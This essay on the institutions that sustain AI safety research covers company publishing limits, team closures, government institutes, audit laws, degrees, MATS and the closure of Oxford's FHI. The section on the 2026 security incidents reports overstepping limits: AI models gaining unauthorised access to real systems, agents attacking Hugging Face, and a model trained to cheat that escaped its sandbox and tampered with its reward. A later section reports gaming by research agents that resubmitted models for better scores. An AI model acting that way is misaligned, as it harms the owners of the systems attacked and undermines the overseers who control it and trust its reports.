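As AI companies began to sell products, from about 2022, they restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of their comments concerned appearances, and claims about AI's benefits passed much more easily than claims about its dangers. The review process may affect research most by deterring it, because researchers who expect a refusal will choose another project. This is one anonymous account, but Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, also mentioned difficulties with publishing when he left, according to GuruFocus' *OpenAI Restructures AGI Readiness Team Amid Adviser Miles Brundage's Departure* (2024).

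The BCL had much less money but more freedom. Its Air Force sponsors had little reason to care what von Foerster published about cognition, whereas an AI company's safety researchers may discover something that embarrasses their employer or helps a competitor. Anthropic publishes a lot, but it removed an entire incident from one of its public risk reports. It also published a review by its model Claude, which rated the incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have included a less detailed version. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

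Company researchers have no tenure either. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email.

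Outsiders can't tell which side is right. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. Von Foerster at least had a hearing when parents complained about his course publication, and he kept his professorship.

The dispute also shows how a company job can conflict with the informal networks AI safety relies on. Researchers are used to discussing their work with friends at other organisations, but a company with valuable secrets has good reason to control those conversations. OpenAI objected to the researchers' use of Signal, a private messaging app, and Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups.

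Some outside researchers now work inside the companies without joining their staff. Anthropic has offered METR access similar to an employee's, except to some secrets such as model designs. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can end the assessors' access but can't fire them, because they work for other organisations.

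### Closures and reorganisations

OpenAI has broken up several safety teams since 2024. A CNBC report carried by NBC DFW covers the first two closures in the table, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the third. The fourth is disputed. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.

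| Team | Period | What became of the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left; some members moved to other OpenAI teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Its leader, Brundage, left for independent policy research; the others moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Six or seven people moved to other teams; its leader became "chief futurist" and later resigned |
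| Preparedness | Reported closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Senior staff in existing teams took responsibility for separate risks |

Counting team closures overstates the damage. Platformer describes the job of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, for example, as promoting the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, though the team's name suggests research. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that its former members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, but couldn't say where.

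The loss of OpenAI's Superalignment team was more serious. The team sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and reportedly never received all the computing power OpenAI had promised. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August 2024.

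But Leike could continue the research at a competitor, while von Foerster's students had no other lab like the BCL to join. Leike is a co-author of Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study of how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. His OpenAI team had also worked on this problem.

The disputed case may be more informative about dispersal. The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. After the Financial Times reported its closure, OpenAI said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives arguments for and against such a division. A central team's warnings are easy to ignore, and assessors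 who sit with the engineers may be heard sooner. But no single team then sees all the risks, and outsiders can't easily tell who is responsible for stopping a dangerous release.

Spreading safety staff across a company's other teams may well make a particular model safer, but it could weaken AI safety as a field even if no one loses a job. For example, a biological-risk assessor in a biology team will probably be promoted by that team's standards and may come to see biology as their profession.

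OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under one vice president in July. In a memo quoted by WIRED, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training and releasing models faster. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names three others who had led safety, ethics or mission work and left around the same time.

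In late 2025 Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was "effectively pulling back" from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. Earlier that year the company had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's internal activity into parts people can interpret, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview of the field. Neither source mentions a closed team or lost jobs. Researchers should drop disappointing methods, and DeepMind's change looks closer to ordinary scientific judgement than to OpenAI's reorganisations. Still, a newcomer trained only in interpretability depends on such decisions by a handful of employers.

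### The security incidents of 2026

While OpenAI was rearranging its safety teams, both it and Anthropic suddenly needed more safety work. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August and said later that month that it had paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises for rewards, for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools that alert staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and automatically pause the model if staff can't resolve the problem in that time.

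Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the effort to April, three months before the company found the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the move alongside the pauses, which makes it look like another response to the incidents. The reassignment was temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

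Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, so it moved about one in twenty of them. It also stopped developing most new product features and transferred some researchers. A company that can do this in a few weeks can respond faster than a university. But most of the moves were temporary, so they are poor evidence that AI safety gained permanent jobs.

Most of what staff did that spring was also ordinary security work, such as removing unnecessary access to sensitive systems and blocking outgoing internet traffic. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* separates security, which protects models from theft and sabotage, from alignment, which should stop the models themselves from causing harm. A better sandbox, the closed environment in which a company tests a model, may prevent an escape without helping staff understand why the model tried to get out.

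Anthropic did try to explain its models' behaviour, and suspected two alignment failures. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and may have explained away evidence that they had reached the real internet. They were also willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

To test whether rewarding a model for cheating could produce such behaviour, researchers then trained one on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The result supports Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training environments contributed to the real incidents, though the company was investigating its own products and had not finished.

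These incidents therefore sustained interest in some alignment questions. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science". But an incident mainly draws attention to the questions it raises. Managers and security staff now attend to cheating in training, while a theorist studying how a future system might reason about its own goals has no comparable emergency to point to.

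### Automated alignment researchers

AI companies could also keep doing alignment research with fewer people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents can do one part of this research. The study also appeared under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The study covered ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and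 the agent posted the result to a forum that all five could read. A shared leaderboard ranked the methods by score. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. Raising a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean so that a method had to do well on all of them. With two tests, a method that closed 90 per cent of one gap and 10 per cent of the other would score 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under an ordinary average.

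On all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Their methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20 per cent.

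Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Employers may care more about the costs. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding chips, and one researcher would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

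The agents still needed people, or at least people's earlier work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

A larger limit is that the agents worked only on faults where a test could measure their success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to check. Even agents that weren't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents noticed. A company might then release a dangerous model, believing it was aligned. If this is right, agents can take over much of the measurable work long before anyone can safely leave them the rest.

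That need not reduce the number of human researchers. Wen and colleagues say the field has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, so automation could free researchers for harder problems. But experienced researchers would benefit more than beginners. A narrow problem with a clear test makes a good first project, and Chen did this study on a fellowship programme at Anthropic. If companies give such projects to agents, fewer newcomers will get the practice they need to judge the agents' harder work. The BCL lost its chance to train successors when its money ran out, but an AI company could stop training them even with plenty of money.

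## Government institutes and legal demand for evaluators

Governments can give AI safety researchers work that doesn't depend on whether companies need beginners. They can employ researchers directly, in posts that usually outlast the people who hold them, and use grants to keep others in universities and nonprofits. They can also legally require companies to buy a service that only trained people can supply, such as an annual safety audit. Companies then have to pay for the work even if their managers and the field's donors lose interest, and someone has to train the people who do it.

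Accounting shows how well legal demand can sustain a profession. The law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited every year, so accountancy firms keep hiring graduates and universities keep teaching them. No law required factories to have a cybernetician inspect their control systems.

### The UK institute

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who became the institute's chair. By mid-2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. Its researchers test leading models before release and study alignment, cyberattacks and the safeguards against misuse. They also work on control, the oversight of AI systems that may be somewhat misaligned. They publish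 Inspect, testing software that anyone can use.

The institute's budget is not far below the roughly $100 million a year that Coefficient Giving has been spending. Taxpayers fund it, so a fall in the value of AI companies' shares might reduce private donations to the field but would not directly reduce the institute's budget.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the institute's name on 14 February 2025. In 2023 the government had promised that the institute would examine all kinds of risk, from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for the new name, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child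 sexual abuse.

Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he wrote that the new name better reflected what the staff had always focused on, and that his department dealt with bias and discrimination elsewhere. He may have been right about what the staff did, but his account doesn't match the 2023 promise. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original mandate. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, criticises the change in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), taking the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI.

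The institute still worked on alignment after its name changed, studying how AI systems could cause harm without anyone misusing them, though bias was no longer in its remit. The examples in the press release all concerned misuse, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, but in his statement to Parliament, Kyle also mentioned risks "from the models themselves". The institute launched a fund for alignment research that summer. In March 2026 a minister confirmed in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute was studying abilities that could help AI evade human control, and how prone models are to misaligned actions.

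The institute has also survived several changes of leadership. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* describes the appointment of Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, as confirming the institute's focus on national security. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) names his successor as Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left the same year. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

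The government has abolished the institute's original parent department, but the institute is due to receive an extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, nearly twice its annual budget. The BCL, by contrast, never recovered after the Air Force closed the office that funded much of its work. The institute's new money is part of a package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. The package also includes £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. Much of the new money for protection against AI risks will therefore pay people who probably think of themselves as biologists or security specialists.

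### Grants outside government

The institute runs three grant programmes for outside researchers.

| Programme | Total | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | 20 projects | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Up to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million for more than 60 projects | £50,000 to £1 million |

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the first programme, which supports research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other essential systems from AI-related failures. The Challenge Fund covers misuse, human oversight and society's resilience. In Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, Hogarth calls alignment and human oversight two of the main open questions in technical AI safety.

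The Alignment Project matters most to the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described its launch as an endorsement of the problem's legitimacy and urgency. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants, in February 2026, went to projects in eight countries. The average grant is about £450,000, enough to employ a few researchers for a year or two. Grantees can also get computing resources and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

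The Alignment Project is less independent of the field's other funders than one might expect of a government project. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists backers including Anthropic, Microsoft and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also paid for the Alignment Journal's first year. The Canadian and Australian governments are backers too, so the project has brought in some public money from abroad.

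It is also less secure than a permanent research council. In February the government expected to open a second round that summer. By August applications were closed, and the institute thought it probably wouldn't run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A doctoral student usually needs at least three years of support, so a single round of grants does little to help a university plan for students.

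### Irving's new nonprofit

Irving left the institute to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley. His co-founders come from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

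The founders want principled reasons to expect a system that behaves well in tests to behave well in situations nobody can test in advance. They don't think any single approach is likely to succeed, so several groups will work on different theories and experiments, and use AI agents to speed up the research.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he was leaving for family reasons, would stay on as an adviser, and considered the institute his favourite job so far. When he joined, he believed that most of the technical safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take" because company researchers tend to pursue a narrow set of strategies. Resolution's founders also value independence because they may find only obstacles to alignment, and they could more easily warn people loudly from outside a company.

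Irving and his colleagues still work on alignment, so his move is not dispersal. At the institute, they met their future partners from Timaeus and built a network of grantees. But the institute has lost experienced alignment researchers, and newcomers may gain less from Resolution, the new nonprofit, than you would expect from the total number of jobs. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that recruiting senior researchers could leave beginners with fewer opportunities. Irving recommends the institute to people early in their careers. If it can keep training them, it could supply nonprofits and companies with researchers even though its senior staff often move on.

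### The US institute and the international network

In November 2023, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, far less than the British institute receives. Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety. The institute's 2024 strategy included research, testing, and support for institutions and communities that worked on AI safety.

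In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to his department's statement, the centre would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It would also compare American AI systems with those of rival countries, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and resist what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation. Its stated tasks no longer included supporting an AI safety community.

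Britain dropped bias and free speech as research topics but expanded alignment research, whereas the United States gave more attention to economic and strategic competition. The institutes' new names don't reflect this difference, so someone judging only by them would probably expect alignment to have suffered equally in both countries.

The institutes also belong to an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes methods rather than a purpose, although the Canadian and Australian institutes have kept "safety" in their own names. A statistician or software engineer could do most of the work the new name describes without joining the field of AI safety.

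### The "cybernetics gap"

Comparing American and foreign AI systems recalls the "cybernetics gap" that people in Washington feared in the early 1960s. That fear helped create the American Society for Cybernetics (ASC) in 1964. The ASC held its first conference in 1967 at the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST. The fear also had some effect outside the society. Umpleby mentions a 1964 conference at Georgetown University on the social impact of cybernetics.

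A society, a grant for a journal and a few conferences were useful, but they gave no university a lasting reason to hire a cybernetician. The BCL's military grants began in 1958, before anyone spoke of a cybernetics gap, and ended while the Cold War continued.

Fear of a rival may be a poor basis for a field because it makes officials want results, which they can often get from established disciplines. In the 1960s they could turn to computer scientists and control engineers. Today the American centre could hire machine-learning engineers and security analysts to compare Chinese and American models without employing anyone to study alignment. Britain's institute pays its own researchers, which gives it a much firmer base than the ASC had, but it doesn't award doctorates or offer tenure.

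### Audits required by law

A legal requirement for annual audits gives employers a steadier reason to hire evaluators. In Illinois, SB 315 requires the AI developers it covers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. In California, AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors, which companies and courts could consult. The register could make AI auditing a recognised occupation, though it doesn't oblige anyone to buy an audit.

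The European Union has given the work to a public authority, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. It can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate serious risks. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, and can fine a developer that refuses access to its model. But it doesn't have to evaluate every model every year, so the number of jobs will depend on how often it uses the power.

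The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It includes most of the leading American developers and could bring evaluators work well before the Illinois audits start. But nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could drop its auditor after an embarrassing report. A university would be unwise to start a degree in AI auditing because of the accord alone.

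Even compulsory audits of the leading developers might create few jobs. Apollo's plan to have six people at OpenAI for four months amounts to two years of full-time work. If ten developers each needed an audit of that size every year, the audits would employ 20 people full-time, compared with the estimated 1,100 people in AI safety in 2025. Laws that made thousands of ordinary businesses audit their hiring or lending software would create far more work, but much of it would concern discrimination, privacy and record-keeping, and few of the auditors would need to know anything about alignment.

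### Alignment research or compliance

An auditor needs a standard to check against, and alignment has few. Irving's experience shows why the type of risk matters. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have safeguards against it. The institute's staff can try to break those safeguards and report the results.

When the institute began to study control, by contrast, no developer had any defences against a model that evaded its overseers, so one team of researchers simulated defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that look for such behaviour, so an auditor would now have defences to examine. Irving calls alignment "subtler still". He describes a spectrum from risks already present to risks yet to appear, and says the work of oversight changes along it.

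Control research came before anything an auditor could check. An audit law mainly funds checking. It could also support research if it required auditors to use the best available tests, because they would then want researchers to develop better ones. The voluntary code of practice for the EU's AI Act encourages this by including loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. But if a law only requires an auditor to confirm that a company followed its own published safety plan, someone with legal or accounting training could do much of the work.

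Companies that choose and pay their own auditors will tend to prefer quick, predictable audits, and an auditor who spends months on an unproven test for deception will cost more than one who uses a standard checklist. A public authority such as the European Commission would have less reason to want a favorable result if it paid for the audit, though it may have trouble matching the salaries that AI companies offer good evaluators.

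Medical research offers a partial precedent. The US National Research Act of 1974 required institutions that received certain federal research grants to have committees review their experiments on people. This created steady work for administrators who know the rules, and they have since formed a profession with its own certification. Bioethicists sit on some of the committees, but the people who write about the underlying moral questions usually hold university posts.

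AI auditing could divide the same way. A researcher who designs tests for deception might find steady work with an auditing firm, but a theorist at Resolution would gain little from the Illinois law. A permanent fund like the Alignment Project would help the theorist more, and governments could pay for one with a small levy on mandatory audits.

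## University posts, students and degree programmes

A permanent research fund could pay theorists for decades, but someone has to train them first, and in most sciences universities do that. Doctoral students learn methods that published papers rarely explain in full, such as how to tell early that an idea won't work, and some of them later teach those methods to others. Students also make a subject harder for a university to drop. Once a university has admitted students to a degree, it needs textbooks, supervisors and examiners until they finish. If new students keep applying, the university has a good reason to replace a lecturer who retires, even if the grant that first funded the post has ended.

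One professor can train many successors. A professor who supervises four doctoral students at a time, each taking four years, would produce about one graduate a year, or about 30 over a 30-year career. Only one of them has to take over the professor's post to keep the field the same size. The rest can start groups elsewhere if other universities want to hire them.

The Macy conferences trained no students. The BCL was mainly a research laboratory for its first decade, and students could work there but had no training programme. It later produced doctoral graduates such as Umpleby, but they taught in other subjects' departments. Umpleby (2015), in *Cybernetics*, reported that no academic programme in the United States covered the whole field. Cybernetics had begun in that country, and most authors in its journals had once been American, but by then most of the articles came from Europe and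 China.

### Degrees in AI safety

Whether AI safety has its own degrees depends on how closely one looks at what they teach. The clearest example is the University of York's PhD in Safe AI, which takes four years full-time. UKRI, the British government's research funder, pays for it through a centre for doctoral training, which recruits and teaches doctoral students in yearly groups. The centre brings together people from computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and economics, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. Applications opened in December 2023 (University of York, *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI*, 2023), so the first graduates should finish around 2028.

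The research is narrower than the name of the degree suggests. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance* describes work on increasingly autonomous systems in changing and uncertain conditions. "Assurance" means giving good reasons to believe a system is safe when people start using it and will remain safe as it and its surroundings change. That approach comes from safety engineering and fits the engineering conception of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. A graduate could apply it to advanced language models, but a maker of driverless cars or hospital robots would probably be just as willing to hire them.

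King's College London leads another UKRI centre, the CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, with Imperial College London. The centre's *PhD programme* concentrates on symbolic AI, in which a system works from explicit rules and descriptions that people can read. For example, if a delivery robot has a rule against entering closed rooms, a program can examine every sequence of moves its rules allow and prove that none ends in a closed room. Language models contain no such readable rules, which is one reason alignment is difficult. Some alignment researchers also hope for mathematical guarantees, so this training has some relevance to them, but much of it concerns a different kind of AI from the one they worry about most.

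A master's degree in AI safety is harder to find. The International Programme on AI Evaluation planned to teach 40 participants between February and May 2026. Its organisers call it a foundation for the first master's degree in its field, so they presumably knew of no other. *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* lists 90 hours of online work, 20 of hands-on courses and 40 in person. A British master's degree usually needs 180 credits, each representing about ten hours of study, so the programme's 150 hours amount to about a twelfth of a degree. That is equivalent to one 15-credit course, the size of several compulsory courses in Northeastern University London's *MSc Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*.

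A single course is probably the easiest way for AI safety to enter a university, because an interested lecturer can add it to an existing degree. The course may disappear when that lecturer leaves.

Degrees in the ethics and policy of AI are better established. Besides Northeastern, at least four British universities have set up a master's degree of this kind.

- Cambridge's began in October 2021 as a two-year part-time course, according to Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*.
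- The University of Leeds' *AI Ethics and Society MSc* is aimed mainly at people without a technical background.
- Imperial planned to take applications from August 2026 for a degree in AI, economics and policy, which Lee and Singleton, in *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree*, describe as a joint project of its business school and its computing department.
- Oxford's new 12-month degree covers law, governance and AI.

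All of these could count as AI safety degrees under the broad conception of safety, but few would under the catastrophic one. The University of Oxford's *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI*, for example, emphasises accountability, fairness, legal responsibility and democratic oversight. Oxford's politics department and law faculty teach the course together, and will probably hire more political scientists and lawyers if it grows.

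Cambridge's degree is unusual because it is run by a research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, rather than a department, as the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI* explains. An interdisciplinary centre can therefore have its own students. All these examples are British, though. In the United States, a student who wants to work on alignment is more likely to take a computer science doctorate with a sympathetic supervisor, as Russell's students do at Berkeley.

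### Training through MATS

MATS trains more people for AI safety than any of these degrees is likely to. By its own count, it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. The summer 2026 group was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, up from 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24. The 2026 mentors included staff of Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

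Selection takes about two months. For the group starting in January 2027, MATS asked applicants to submit written answers and two references and to take a 20-minute test of reasoning with numbers, probabilities and shapes. Those who wanted to do experimental research then took further assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants still under consideration chose mentors, who could interview them or set more work. Mentors and applicants then ranked one another, and MATS used both sets of rankings to decide who received an offer.

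Until the summer of 2026, each mentor's stream at MATS reviewed its own applications, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's selection data. A shared first stage may help applicants no mentor has heard of, which would suit MATS's aim of finding people it thinks traditional routes might overlook.

A fellowship and a doctorate differ most in length and in what people have at the end. The University of York's doctorate is a useful comparison because the university's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) states the funding for one of its places.

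| | MATS fellowship | York PhD in Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks; fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months | Four years full-time |
| Money | $19,200, plus $24,000 for computing and free housing | £20,780 a year in 2025 |
| Supervision | Mostly researchers at companies, nonprofits and government institutes | University staff |
| Result | A research project and contacts in the field | A doctorate |

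A MATS fellow receives about three times as much per week as a York student, even before counting the fellow's housing. The fellow also works with someone who may know of a job, and finds out within three months whether the research suits them. MATS has recently accepted about 80 per cent of the fellows who applied for an extension.

A doctoral student has time to work on a problem for a year without results, and has to defend the eventual result before examiners who didn't help produce it. University posts usually require a doctorate, and most people need such a post to supervise doctoral students of their own. Wundt could train experimental psychologists partly because he held a chair. Transformer argues that credentials and years of training also help scientists earn the public's trust.

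MATS does produce teachers of its own. Its alumni have started more than 30 organisations and research teams, and one of these, Apollo Research, now supplies mentors to MATS. In the winter of 2023–24, 48 per cent of fellows were studying for a degree, so for many of them MATS was an addition to university rather than a substitute for it.

According to MATS, 75 per cent of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. An earlier post put the share working in AI safety and security at about 80 per cent. Both figures may be too high, depending on how MATS counted. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that a 2025 survey of alumni drew only 123 replies, heavily weighted towards people who had done well or stayed involved. Some alumni have gone on to help make models more capable. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one reported working on Anthropic's pretraining team, which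 handles the first and largest stage of training a model.

Even so, the field appears to rely heavily on MATS. Three-quarters of 500 people is 375, about a third of the 1,100 full-time workers in the 2025 estimate, though that estimate is probably too low. Even a somewhat smaller share would be a lot for a programme that depends on a few donors. If the donors stopped paying, MATS could finish its last group within three months and close, whereas York would normally have to see its doctoral students through their degrees.

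### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed despite having a university's name behind it, a famous founder and plenty of money. Nick Bostrom started it in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur. Sandberg (2024) recalls in FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes studied less important subjects to pay the bills. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and had about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

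By then FHI was no longer short of money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. Much of it was never spent. The faculty had few administrators to handle new appointments, and in 2020 it froze both hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

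Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He reports that FHI had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant paid into its account, after both the funder and the university had approved the money. The university gave no specific reason for its decision to close the institute. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research". It acknowledged FHI's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work.

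Sandberg also blames FHI. Its leaders did not invest enough in university politics, he writes, and several times they badly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take a message. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives examples of what annoyed the faculty. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university.

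The university suspended Bostrom in 2023 while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996, for which he had publicly apologised. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, the university later said that the email had nothing to do with the closure and that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have started the decline, though it may have lost FHI support when the institute needed allies.

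FHI also had little that Oxford was obliged to continue. Bostrom protected his researchers from teaching. From 2018 the institute paid for doctoral students whose research was close to its own, but they took their degrees in subjects such as law, engineering and zoology. Its Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years at FHI but no degree. Most of the institute's researchers had contracts of two or three years, and it offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them. The short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people, but they also meant the university could end the institute by letting them run out.

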